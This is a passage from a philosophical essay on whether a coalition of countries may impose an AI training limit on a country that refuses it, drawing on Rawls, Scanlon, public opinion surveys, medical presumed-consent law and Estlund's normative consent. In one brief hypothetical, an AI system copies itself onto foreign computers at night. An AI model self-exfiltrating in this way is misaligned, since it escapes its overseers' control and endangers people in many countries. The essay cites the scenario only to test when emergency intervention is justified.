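The example treats B as a single party with one opinion, but we could just as well imagine asking each of its citizens. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls chose to imagine representatives of whole peoples, who don't know the size or strength of the people they represent. Charles Beitz, a political theorist, had argued twenty years earlier that the veil should cover individuals worldwide, because the country people are born in is as much a matter of luck as their talents.

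This matters a lot in the example. Suppose B has 50 million people in a world of eight billion. Someone who doesn't know where she lives has about a 0.6% chance of living in B, so a 2% cost to B costs her about 0.0125 percentage points in expectation. Even by B's estimate, the limit reduces risk by 0.1 points, eight times as much. If she wants the highest expected wealth, she accepts the limit whoever is right about the danger, and would do so even if it cost B 15% of its wealth.

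So a veil over individuals can remove the bias of B's government but also give almost no weight to the burden on B's citizens. Counting states instead of individuals gives much the same result for a country of B's size, which is one of nearly 200 states. The two methods give very different results for India, which is also one state but has more than a sixth of the world's people.

Scanlon's test protects small groups better, because each person brings her own objection. It also reveals differences that the 2% average hides, since an engineer in B may lose her career while a farmer may hardly notice the limit. If only governments are parties, neither of them is counted. Kant's view shows how much depends on who is counted. He gave a vote only to men who were their own masters, and expected women, servants and hired labourers to obey the laws those men approved.

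### Experiments behind a veil

Psychologists and political scientists have tried to find out experimentally what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Frohlich and Oppenheimer worked with 34 groups of five university students. The students ranked principles for distributing income, then chose one in each of four practice rounds. After each choice, a random draw put them in one of five income classes, and they received a real dollar for every $10,000 of imaginary income. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Frohlich's experiments found support for mixed principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and otherwise allow some maximising.

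Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, brought the method to AI in 2023. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101, excluding the rest mainly for failing a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer programs, though the researchers told participants this only in the fourth study. Some fields had many more trees than others, and an AI assistant could help. Each participant chose the assistant's principle, which was either to help the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible. Some chose before they knew which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

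In the second study, with 776 usable participants, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). The same pattern appeared in three of the other studies. In the remaining one, the researchers showed the same charts of the outcomes but replaced the descriptions with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant difference. The way a principle is described can apparently affect whether people agree to it behind a veil.

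The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would make the same choice again. In the second study, they looked at people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now earn more under the other principle. Of those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66% kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. This is decent evidence that people can stand by an agreement made under fair conditions after those conditions end. Still, a third of those who had chosen behind the veil changed their minds once they knew they would earn less under their chosen principle, and the second choice was only hypothetical.

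A larger difference between the experiment and B's case is that the instructions told participants what each principle would do. The participants disagreed about whom to help, whereas B and the coalition disagree about what the limit would do. A closer test would give participants two conflicting estimates of a risk without telling them which side they were on.

The stakes were also low, since nobody in the first study could earn more than £1.50 from the harvest. About four-fifths of the participants came from studies open only to UK residents. No experiment can put people fully behind the veil, either. *Justice After Identity* points out that a wealthy person who tries to reason as if she didn't know her position still has a lifetime's experience of being wealthy.

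### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll comes closer to the thin conditions. The organisers survey a sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it with one another and with experts, and then survey them again. Participants keep their own values and interests, but they are better informed and nobody is forcing them.

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes several consultations of this sort on technology. In 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, in small online groups, to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI. Each had more than 1,000 participants from several countries, who discussed questions such as how open chatbots should be with their users and how long companies should keep data. In 2023,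 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, its answers were less biased than the standard model's.

These projects show that large groups in many countries can deliberate about AI. But they deliberated about how a company's products should behave, which is a very different question from whether one group of countries may limit AI training in another. The Anthropic result concerns the quality of a model and is not evidence that anyone outside the thousand participants had agreed to the principles.

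Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation that would begin with AI systems interviewing people and summarising their answers, then move to live online discussion and eventually to citizens' assemblies. She concedes that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, partly because AI models tend to understate the moral differences among the people whose views they summarise. She suggests reporting results by region so that disagreements stay visible.

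The coalition could try something similar on a small scale by paying for an independent deliberative poll in B before it imposes the limit. If most participants favoured the limit after hearing both estimates, the result would be far better evidence of what B would accept than any thought experiment. The poll would still give the opinion of a sample rather than B's consent, and B might well resent the coalition for bypassing its government.

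### What surveys found

Ordinary surveys are faster and cover more countries, but respondents usually answer without hearing evidence. Surveys can still show whether people who support a goal also support a particular rule and whoever would make it.

Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Spain) for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Depending on the country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Ukrainian-language article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Asked to choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks and continuing it for significant benefits, between 45% and 51% preferred a pause, and between 31% and 40% preferred to continue. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that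 support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. In every country, therefore, some people who saw at least a moderate risk did not choose a pause.

Few surveys mention a drawback of safety rules. This one came close by asking whether people would accept their country falling behind in AI for the sake of safety. In Canada and Britain, 53% would, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). American opinion was less consistent. Among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44% preferred a pause and 40% preferred to continue, but nearly half thought the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Some of them may want a pause only if every other country pauses too, which is a different rule from the one they were asked about.

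Small changes in wording may also change poll results substantially. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, gives the exact questions from five American polls. In late September, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults whether AI companies should stop or slow the development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose stop or slow. About a week earlier, CBS News and YouGov had asked 2,051 adults what companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, without mentioning safety, and 55% wanted them to stop or slow down. News between the two polls may explain part of the gap. But a pause that ends with a safety evaluation is also easier to accept than one with no stated end, and a coalition that cites the 77% should be offering the first kind.

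People's views on rules also depend on who is harmed. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* reports on a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the United Kingdom. When the researchers described different effects of AI on employment, support for strict workplace rules was highest in scenarios where jobs disappeared without extra profit for firms, and fell sharply in those where new jobs appeared as well.

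All six countries in the Politico poll are rich Western democracies, which makes them more likely members of the coalition than stand-ins for B. Gallup's survey of 37 countries found that optimism about AI outweighs concern, although worry is high in the West (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of the 37, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People can like AI and still want limits on it, but the fears of six Western publics don't represent world opinion.

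The best evidence on whom people would trust to make the rules is Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026). Pew surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries between February and May 2026. In the median country, 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% trusted the United States and 34% trusted the European Union. The EU ranked first and China last in a 2025 survey, but that survey covered a different set of 25 countries, so the two results don't show a change of opinion.

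People can trust a foreign power to regulate AI well without accepting its rules at home, so these figures probably also overstate how many would welcome a limit from abroad. In half of the 12 countries, people trusted their own government to regulate AI more than they trusted any of the three powers. In Pakistan and Bangladesh about eight in ten did. If B resembles those countries, its citizens might well favour a limit on AI, but they would want their own government to set it.

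## Presumed consent in medical emergencies

Polls and thought experiments can only estimate what country B would accept. Emergency doctors act on similar estimates when a patient is unconscious and can't say whether she wants treatment, and few people think they should wait until she wakes up. The coalition may therefore compare itself to a doctor who presumes a patient's consent, though the law allows doctors to do this only under strict conditions.

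### The emergency exception

A doctor who treats a competent adult without her consent normally commits battery, the civil wrong of touching someone unlawfully, even if the treatment is skilful and helps her. In the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), Justice Robins described the exception for emergencies, relying partly on an American textbook. Together with hospital guidance on surgery, his account gives five conditions:

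- *Grave and imminent harm.* Waiting for consent would expose the patient to a risk of death or serious injury that prompt treatment would avoid.
- *Nobody to ask.* The patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available.
- *No known refusal.* A reasonable person would agree to the treatment, this patient probably would too, and the doctor has no reason to believe otherwise.
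- *Only what can't wait.* A surgeon who finds an unexpected disease during an operation may deal with it if the patient's life depends on it, but not if it can safely wait, according to University Hospital Southampton's *The ear the tube and the testis*.
- *Consent as soon as possible.* The excuse for not asking is that asking would take too long. Once the patient can decide, or someone with authority to decide for her arrives, the excuse is gone.

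Australian Emergency Law (2021), a legal blog, rejects the common claim that an unconscious patient has given "implied consent", because people imply consent by what they do and an unconscious patient has done nothing to imply it. By contrast, someone who queues for a vaccination and watches the people in front roll up their sleeves implies that she wants one.

Justice Robins also thought it more accurate to say that necessity protects the doctor. But he added that the law sets consent aside because it assumes that the patient, as a reasonable person, would want help. The patient's need gives the doctor a reason to act, and the assumption about her wishes limits what the doctor may do. If the doctor learns that the assumption is false, her need alone does not justify treatment.

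### A card refusing blood

On 30 June 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, aged 57, to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. She was unconscious and bleeding heavily after a collision that had killed her husband. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, first gave her fluids that contained no blood. A nurse then found a card in her purse, written in French and signed by Malette, but with no date or witness's signature. It stated that she was a Jehovah's Witness, wanted no blood under any circumstances and fully realised what this meant. It also listed the alternatives she would accept.

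Shulman knew what was on the card. When Malette's blood pressure dropped sharply, he decided she needed blood to survive and gave her the transfusions himself. About three hours later her daughter arrived, objected strongly and signed a document prohibiting them, but Shulman refused to stop. Malette made a very good recovery and sued him.

The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and with good motives, and may well have saved Malette's life. The judge still ordered him to pay $20,000 for battery, and the Court of Appeal upheld the award. Shulman argued that the damages should be nominal because the treatment had turned out so well. The court saw some merit in this argument but did not reduce the award, since the trial judge had found that the battery caused Malette mental and emotional suffering.

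Shulman's main argument was that a refusal should count only if a doctor has first explained the risks to the patient, which nobody could do while Malette was unconscious. The court replied that she plainly meant her instructions for situations in which nobody could advise her. He also argued that he had good reason to doubt whether the card expressed her wishes, because she might have left her religion, signed under pressure from her family, or changed her mind if a doctor had told her that she was about to die. The court accepted that evidence of this sort would have entitled him to treat her like any other emergency patient, but he had no such evidence.

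The patient in Malette resembles Enoch's unconscious Christian Scientist, a case he was unsure about. The court ruled for the patient, although most people in her position would have wanted a blood transfusion. It held that a patient "has the final say" and that a doctor may not replace her decision with his own.

Other courts have been more willing to disregard refusals. Griffith's *Werth v. Taylor* summarises a Michigan case in which Cindy Werth, another Jehovah's Witness, had signed a form refusing blood two months before she gave birth to twins. The court held that a refusal overrides medical necessity only if a fully informed, competent adult makes it at the time of treatment. The Global Health and Human Rights Database's *In re T* describes an English case in which a patient refused blood under her mother's undue influence, when she was in no condition to decide. The appeal court held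 that the hospital had lawfully given her blood, but also affirmed that adults generally have the right to refuse treatment, even when the consequences are dire.

### Mill's bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill described an emergency much like Enoch's unsafe bridge, in which the person in danger is awake. A man is about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

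Ontario law covers a similar situation. The explanatory note to the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Bill 19* describes emergency treatment of people who seem capable of deciding but can't communicate because of a language barrier or a disability. Practitioners must first take reasonable steps to make communication possible, and they must have no reason to believe the patient doesn't want the treatment. The CRTO's *When can you treat a patient without consent?*, guidance from the regulator of Ontario's respiratory therapists, adds that further delay must threaten to prolong the patient's apparent suffering or put her at risk of serious bodily harm.

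Mill's case for stopping the man depends on the bridge being certain to collapse and on there being no time to warn him. If the bridge is only dangerous, nobody but the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

Medical practice is stricter still once a patient has refused treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a hypothetical competent man who refuses a safe operation because he misunderstands a simple medical fact. The operation would save him from a moderate disability, and there is no time to correct his mistake. Current practice forbids doctors to strap him to the bed and operate, although Mill's reasoning might seem to allow it because the man doesn't want to become disabled.

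### Research without consent

Experimenting on an unconscious patient is harder to defend than treating her, because the researcher also wants to learn something. But the only way to find out whether a drug helps people whose hearts have stopped is to give it to some of them. In the United States, a moratorium shut down most resuscitation research for almost four years, according to *Research Without Consent* (2003), a review in an emergency medicine journal. It ended after the Food and Drug Administration created what its *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996) calls a "narrow exception" to the consent requirement.

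The rule, 21 CFR 50.24, leaves the decision to an institutional review board, an ethics committee that must approve a study before it begins. A doctor with no other part in the study must agree. The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* requires the board to find that the patients' lives are in danger, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and that the study couldn't practicably go ahead without the exception. The patients must be unable to consent, with too little time to get consent from their representatives, and there must be no reasonable way to identify them beforehand. The study must also offer them a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal studies and other earlier evidence.

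Researchers must still work out how long the treatment will remain useful and try to reach the patient's legal representative within that time. If they can't find one, they try to give a family member the chance to object. They must tell the patient what happened as soon as feasible, and she may leave the study at any time without penalty. According to Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, some of these patients are conscious but are in shock or have no time to think about the risks.

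The rule also requires researchers to consult representatives of the communities where the study will take place and from which its patients will come. They must publish the study's plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand and its results afterwards. The FDA's guidance on the rule, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), distinguishes consultation from disclosure. Consultation is a discussion that the board considers before it decides, while disclosure only gives people information. For a study of traumatic injuries, for example, the guidance suggests approaching teenage boys, who are at greater risk of car accidents, as well as their parents and high schools. It warns boards that a poorly attended meeting doesn't prove that a community has no objection.

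A board may exclude a group that opposes a study, such as a religious sect, or keep the study out of a community that objects strongly. But the FDA says that consultation is not consent, and that a community's leaders can't consent on behalf of its members. The rule also doesn't guarantee individuals a way to opt out in advance, although a board may offer them a bracelet or wallet card for doing so.

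Some institutions go further than the rule requires. At UT Health San Antonio, the board first approves a study only in principle and is likely to give full approval if consultation shows a positive consensus. This gives the community something close to a veto. Such safeguards may also discourage research. *Research Without Consent* found that researchers used the exception infrequently in its first years and mentions many perceived obstacles to using it.

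### Country B as the patient

Justice Robins, Mill and the FDA wrote about individuals, not governments or AI. The coalition can borrow their reasoning only if it shows that its relation to B is similar enough to the cases they discussed.

The most obvious difference from a medical emergency is still that the coalition can ask B. Treaties take years because countries are slow to agree, not because asking them is slow. The emergency exception covers a doctor who has no time to ask, but not one who has asked and dislikes the answer.

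If B's parliament has already voted against the limit, the vote rules out presumed consent, as Malette's card did. Even the Michigan rule wouldn't help the coalition, because B can refuse at the time and with full information. The coalition might suspect that the refusal isn't really B's own, perhaps because a powerful ally pressed B, as T's mother pressed her. But it would need evidence, and since B can still answer, the obvious remedy is to ask again without the ally present.

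A better prediction of B's attitude wouldn't remove the refusal either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that algorithms or large language models will reliably predict when patients who refuse a treatment would later be glad to have had it. This is a problem for anyone who thinks consent matters only because it protects patients' health, but it changes little for those who think the decision belongs to the patient.

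Mill's bridge example doesn't fit much better, because B has heard the warning and disputes that going without the limit is unsafe. In the earlier example, even the coalition put the risk of catastrophe without the limit at 4%, which Mill would call a danger rather than a certainty. To the extent that the risk falls on B alone, his argument allows the coalition only to warn B.

The emergency model does fit a much smaller measure. Suppose an AI system in B begins copying itself onto computers abroad at three in the morning, and nobody in B's government answers the telephone. The coalition blocks the data centre's foreign connections for six hours and keeps calling. The harm is imminent, the coalition can't reach anyone in B's government, the measure covers only what can't wait, and B can reverse it when its ministers wake up. If B has never objected to this kind of help, the coalition can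 reasonably presume that it would agree.

Even then, the coalition should have asked earlier. The US research rule applies only where nobody can reasonably identify the patients in advance, but the coalition can easily list the countries with large data centres. It could ask each country now what that country would want in such an emergency, and would then have either prior consent or an explicit refusal like the one on Malette's card.

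### What better design could fix

A limit on training lasts much longer than a transfusion, but the coalition could give it an expiry date. Suppose the danger is new, B has not yet taken a position, and the limit lapses after 90 days unless B agrees to renew it. The coalition would then presume B's consent only while B studied the evidence. If the coalition could renew the limit without B's agreement, the expiry date would only be a review date.

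The coalition would probably dislike this arrangement, because B could let the limit lapse while the danger remained. But a danger that lasts for years is more like a chronic illness than a haemorrhage, and a doctor can't treat a chronic illness by presuming the consent of a patient who is awake.

A doctor also normally has a fiduciary relationship with her patient, which means she must act for the patient's good rather than her own. The coalition has no such relationship with B, and its companies might profit from holding B's companies back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the need for robust consent grows as the practitioner becomes "more conflicted and unsupervised". By that standard, a coalition that judges its own case needs B's consent more than a doctor would need a patient's.

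The coalition could learn from the research rule, which takes the decision away from the people who want the study. A panel that included countries without chipmakers could decide whether the limit was necessary, and independent monitors could recommend ending it. The coalition could publish its evidence and consult the people in B whom the limit would affect most, such as engineers and companies that planned to use larger models. It should also pay for the consultation, as the FDA expects a study's sponsor to do. When a US board refuses to approve an emergency study, the sponsor must tell the FDA and any other board considering a similar one. A similar duty to report rejections would stop the coalition from quietly taking a rejected limit to a friendlier panel.

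These measures would make the limit fairer and might remove some of B's objections, but they would not give the coalition B's consent. B would also still be in a worse position than a patient in a trial, who can leave without penalty. If B leaves, the coalition stops supplying the input, and without that threat the limit would only be advice.

The requirement of direct benefit is also hard to meet, because B expects the limit to do it more harm than good. A review board can check the benefit a researcher hopes for against animal studies, but nobody has tested whether a limit on training would prevent the feared catastrophe.

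### Danger to other people

The Ontario Court of Appeal noted that the state's interest in protecting innocent third parties was irrelevant in the transfusion case because nobody else was at risk. The court also accepted that a state may sometimes require medical procedures to remove a health threat to the community. A model that escaped from B could harm people in many countries, so quarantine is a better comparison for the coalition to use than emergency treatment.

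However, quarantine does not rely on presumed consent, and neither does stopping a neighbour's bonfire beside a dry forest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, public health measures usually need little or no individual consent, and governments change traffic rules without asking every driver. But a health officer who isolates an infectious man acts under the laws of the man's own country, where the man can usually vote and go to court, whereas B's citizens have no vote in the coalition.

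Mill's warning about the bridge also has less force here, because he let people judge only the risks that they take themselves. He held that society may restrain conduct that harms others, but he denied that every probability of harm justifies interference. His example of poisons is closer to B's case than the bridge is. If people used poison only for murder, a ban would be right, but they also use it for innocent purposes, which a ban would obstruct. He added that a ban on selling something infringes the liberty of the buyer rather than the seller. The coalition's governments therefore can't answer B simply by saying that sellers may choose their customers.

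Mill preferred a register in which the seller recorded the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose. The coalition could similarly ask B to report every training run above a certain size, which would burden B much less than a ban. But a register works mainly by making poisoners afraid of being caught, so it would do less to prevent what the coalition fears most, a model escaping the control of an honest developer.

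## When refusing consent would itself be wrong

Once country B has refused the limit, the coalition can hardly presume that B agrees. But the coalition could argue that B was wrong to refuse and that a wrongful refusal doesn't count. This is the idea of normative consent, which *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (Estlund, 2005) presented as a new kind of hypothetical consent.

### Void consent and void refusal

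Estlund asks how one person can come to have authority over another, meaning the power to give her a duty to do something by telling her to do it. On the consent theory he attacks, which is close to Simmons's, nobody has this power over an adult who hasn't agreed to it, and an agreement made under duress is void. The theory has no similar test for refusals, so a refusal blocks authority however bad the reasons for it. Estlund proposes that a refusal can also be void, and often is when refusing is wrong. The person then has the same duty to obey as if she had agreed.

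A wrongful refusal to consent is more like an agreement to become a slave than like consent at gunpoint. Consent at gunpoint is void because it doesn't express what the person wants, whereas a wrongful refusal may. Simmons's conditions rule out an agreement to become a slave even if it is sincere. Estlund accepts that his appeal to symmetry has no force against someone who thinks such an agreement binds. Anyone who thinks it doesn't bind already believes that morality can cancel a sincere choice to accept authority, so they need a reason why it can never cancel a choice to reject it.

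One such reason may be that cancelling consent to slavery leaves a person free, while cancelling a refusal puts her under someone's orders. Voiding a refusal might also achieve less than Estlund thinks. *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited* (Hagemeier, 2022) develops the philosopher Thomas Christiano's suggestion that a person whose refusal is void has neither refused nor consented. A man who sincerely agrees to join a gang hasn't refused to join just because his agreement is void. If the same is true of refusals, B's wrongful refusal would entitle the coalition to ask again, but B would have no duty to obey in the meantime.

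### The flight attendant

In Estlund's main example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash says to a passenger, Joe, "You! I need you to do as I say!" Joe's boarding the plane did not count as agreeing to obey her, but he acts wrongly if he refuses now. Consent theory implies that by refusing he also escapes her authority. Estlund finds this implausible because Joe would owe his freedom to being "despicable".

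In Estlund's example, the flight attendant makes a small mistake. She orders Joe to fetch bandages from what remains of an overhead compartment, and Joe correctly believes that it would be wiser to secure fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high. A duty to help might require Joe to follow her only as long as she leads well, so a duty to obey her despite some mistakes shows that she has authority.

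This makes the coalition's claim over B more demanding than it first appears. If the coalition had authority over B, B would have to obey a limit somewhat lower than the evidence supports, even if B's engineers could point to the error in the coalition's calculation.

Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, sets out the argument formally. Its core is as follows:

1. If a person's refusal of authority is void, she is under whatever authority she would have been under had she consented. (This is what "void" means here.)
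2. Her consent would have put her under the authority. (Assumption)
3. A refusal of authority is void if it is wrong. (Assumption)
4. So a person who wrongly refuses authority is under it anyway.
5. The fact that a person hasn't consented blocks authority only if a refusal would have blocked it. (Assumption)
6. So a person whom nobody asked is under the authority if it would have been wrong for her to refuse it.

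The last two steps answer the objection that people can't wrongly refuse something nobody offered them. Estlund agrees that these people have done nothing wrong, but he asks what they lost by not getting the offer. If a refusal would have been void, neither consenting nor refusing would have had any effect.

This reply assumes that we know a refusal would have been wrong, but we often find that out by asking. In *Normative Consent and Authority*, Estlund (2017) gives the example of Jen, who has said that she will help Len clean the garage on some Saturday soon. Whether she may refuse to do it tomorrow depends partly on what else she has planned, and Len may not know this until he asks. B might likewise have a reason to refuse that the coalition has never considered, such as a hospital system that depends on the model B is about to train.

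Koltonski (2013), in an earlier article also called *Normative Consent and Authority*, argues that the account is incoherent. The account relies on a situation in which B would come under the coalition's authority if it consented but not if it refused. But if B's refusal is void, B is under that authority either way, so by the account's own principle the situation is morally impossible. Estlund replies that the situation only has to be logically possible. That seems to answer the charge of incoherence, since we can work out what borrowers would owe if promises had no force, even if we believe that promises do have force. Still, it is odd to tell B that it must obey because its consent would have mattered in a situation that could never arise.

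Estlund doesn't claim to have proved his assumptions. In his 2011 reply, he calls normative consent a "provisional leap", worth making to see whether it leads to a good theory. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it is a weak basis for telling a country that its refusal doesn't count.

### Does the refusal matter at all?

The transitivity argument also applies to normative consent. Estlund calls it the bypass objection and discusses a version by the moral philosopher Judith Thomson. In the plane crash, people are hurt and the flight attendant knows what to do. If these facts make it wrong for Joe to refuse, they seem enough by themselves to give him a duty to obey.

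Estlund answers that Joe's question is whether it would be wrong to refuse to give the flight attendant new authority over him, not whether she already has it. Suppose a driver asks a passenger to agree to follow her reasonable requests about looking after the car. Refusing might be rude enough to be wrong, even if the driver has no authority yet. That rudeness is a reason to agree, which is different from a duty to obey. Estlund later adds that even if other facts explain why Joe ought to agree, his duty to agree may still explain something.

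He also thinks the direct account leaves something out. If a believer's religion is true, a temple to her god might be of great value, but strangers have no duty to obey her orders to help build it. They may well have a duty to obey someone who is organising a rescue at sea. Since both tasks may be important, Estlund explains the difference by saying that it would be wrong to refuse the rescuer's authority but not the believer's. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because refusing the rescuer is presumably wrong because someone will drown, which returns us to Thomson's view.

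In *Against Normative Consent*, Frank (2016) turns the objection into a dilemma. If Joe already has a duty to do exactly what he would be agreeing to do, his consent is superfluous, as a promise not to kill someone for pleasure would be. If he has only a more general duty, he has some choice about how to fulfil it. Frank imagines neighbours who agree that each will lend the others one garden tool a month. An owner has to lend a tool, but no neighbour can insist that it be the hedge trimmer.

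The choice of how to fulfil a duty matters especially for B. Even if B has a duty to help prevent an AI catastrophe, it might do so by passing its own law, admitting inspectors or joining a different group of countries. B would have a duty to accept the coalition's limit only if nothing else would fulfil its duty to help prevent the catastrophe, and Frank would then say that this duty already requires B to comply.

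Frank is probably too quick to conclude that consent adds nothing when a duty already exists. People often want a promise from someone who already ought to act, because they need to rely on her. Estlund bases his argument for a duty to consent on this need for assurance.

### Why anyone should have to agree

Estlund thinks people founding a competent democracy (one that tends to make good enough decisions) should each promise to obey it, because that assures everyone else that the laws will work. Henry Richardson, another political philosopher, objected that people in an established democracy may trust one another enough without such promises. If so, Estlund hasn't shown that they have any duty to consent.

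Estlund's answer relies on what he calls the compliance gap, the difference between how much people actually obey the law and how much they would if they generally believed it had authority. He cites a US tax authority estimate that ordinary tax evasion cost the country $353 billion in 2001. He guesses that many people who break the law think they are morally justified, which they could hardly think if they had promised to obey. If closing the gap would do enough good, everyone has a duty to make that promise. He presents this as a conjecture, and the tax figure adds little support because it doesn't show how much more people would have paid if they had promised.

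Other countries may likewise be willing to hold back from training large models only if they can rely on B to do the same. A promise from B would then be very useful, and refusing to make it might be wrong. But the others only need B to promise to stay below the current limit. Accepting the coalition's authority would mean promising to obey whatever limit it sets next year, which they don't need. Estlund is also discussing a democracy's authority over its own citizens, who can vote to change its laws, whereas B has no vote in the coalition.

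### What is missing without actual consent

Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, argues that theories of this kind lack too many of consent's virtues to explain why people have a duty to obey the state. In one of his examples, which Estlund discusses, someone ought to have agreed to help a friend move into a new apartment but did not. It would be odd for the friend to treat her in every way that would be appropriate if she had. Estlund accepts this and adds that gratitude, for instance, would make no sense. He claims only that her duty to obey would be the same.

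In 2005 Estlund modelled void refusals on void consent, and he later counted it as a virtue of normative consent that it kept some connection to the person's will. But in the 2017 chapter he says we can't infer anything about his appetite from the fact that he would have eaten a sandwich if he had done as morality required. He concludes that the distinctive part of his theory is in one respect "anti-voluntarist", because its point is that some exercises of the will have no moral effect. A version that takes account of people's actual aims, as in Jen's case, may retain some link with what they want. Even so, a coalition that relies on normative consent is overriding B's decision and shouldn't claim to be respecting it.

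Normative consent also does not permit the coalition to enforce the limit. Estlund notes that many refusals are binding even when they are wrong. If a man has often lent his friend his car, she may be wrong to refuse him hers for a trip to the cinema, but he still may not take it. A refusal of sex forbids it even when the refusal is wrong. By contrast, someone who *never* lets her roommate play his stereo eventually loses the power to object. Estlund admits he has no general test for telling these cases apart.

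Edmundson exploits this difficulty in one example, where a rich man who has just received a $5 bill in change wrongly refuses to give it to a destitute man who needs food. If wrongful refusals are void, it seems we should treat the money as already given. Gopal Sreenivasan, another critic, raised a similar objection. Estlund replies that a transfer of money would permit the poor man to do things to the rich one, such as physically keeping him away from the bill, whereas normative consent "permits nothing" and only gives people a duty to obey.

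Estlund needs to explain why a wrongful refusal of consent can be void when it would leave someone with a duty to pay a large part of her income in tax, while a wrongful refusal of even a gentle kiss still makes the kiss impermissible. He suggests that people have a stronger interest in not being open to interference than in being free of duties that nobody enforces, but he calls the deeper explanation an important unanswered question.

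If he is right, the coalition gains much less than it wants. B's wrongful refusal might give B a duty to stay below the limit, but it would not permit the coalition to block shipments from other suppliers or disable B's data centres. The coalition may still be free to stop selling its own input, but for some other reason.

### When B's refusal would be wrong

Estlund doesn't specify exactly what makes it wrong to refuse authority. In B's case, at least four things would have to be true:

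- *The danger is real.* If models above the limit pose no serious threat to other people, B does nothing wrong by declining to give them up.
- *The rule works.* The limit must substantially reduce the danger. If developers could easily get the same dangerous abilities from several smaller models, B would be giving up its plans for very little.
- *The terms are fair.* The coalition must keep to the limit itself and make a reasonable effort to share the cost.
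- *No less imposing rule-maker is available.* If B would accept the same limit from a body in which it had a vote, or would pass it as its own law and admit inspectors, then it can refuse the coalition without refusing to prevent the catastrophe.

The coalition doesn't have to be perfect. Estlund describes a state that collects taxes for national defence and sometimes divides the burden a little unfairly. He thinks citizens may still be wrong to refuse its authority if it makes a competent and honest effort. So B can't refuse just because its share of the burden is slightly too high. B can refuse if the coalition exempts its own laboratories, because that would show it wasn't trying to be fair.

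The requirement that no less imposing rule-maker be available is probably the hardest to meet. After a crash, there may be only one trained person in the cabin and no time to find another. Governments usually have more options and time.

All four conditions have to hold. If the coalition were 80% sure of each, and they were independent, it should be only about 41% sure that B's refusal was wrong. Even if all four hold, B might have good reason to doubt one of them. Suppose Joe reasonably mistakes the flight attendant for a confused passenger in a borrowed jacket. He isn't obviously acting wrongly, and it would be strange if his mistake put him under her authority. B and the coalition disagree about the size of the risk, so B's refusal may be a similar mistake.

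### Danger to other people

Estlund also considers a drowning man who shouts, "Get in and help me!" Anyone who can easily save him ought to, but not because he gave an order. They would have the same duty if he had only shouted that he was drowning. Likewise, B may have a duty to do much of what the coalition wants even without an order. If B's next training run is likely to kill people abroad, B has a duty to stop it as soon as it learns of the danger, whether from the coalition, a journalist or its own engineers.

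We also don't need a person's consent to stop her from seriously endangering others. In the case of the bonfire beside the dry forest, it doesn't matter whether the neighbour would have agreed or ought to have agreed. Where this argument applies to B, B's consent is irrelevant. B might have excellent reasons for refusing to join the coalition's scheme and still have to stop that particular run.

The argument from danger can also justify force, which normative consent can't. But it justifies only as much as the danger requires. If inspections would be enough, a ban would go too far. The argument applies to the coalition's own laboratories as much as to B's. It gives the coalition no general authority, just as stopping a neighbour's bonfire doesn't give anyone a right to run their garden. If B could prove that a particular model above the limit was safe, the coalition could no longer appeal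 to danger to stop it, whereas a coalition with real authority might still be able to insist on the limit.

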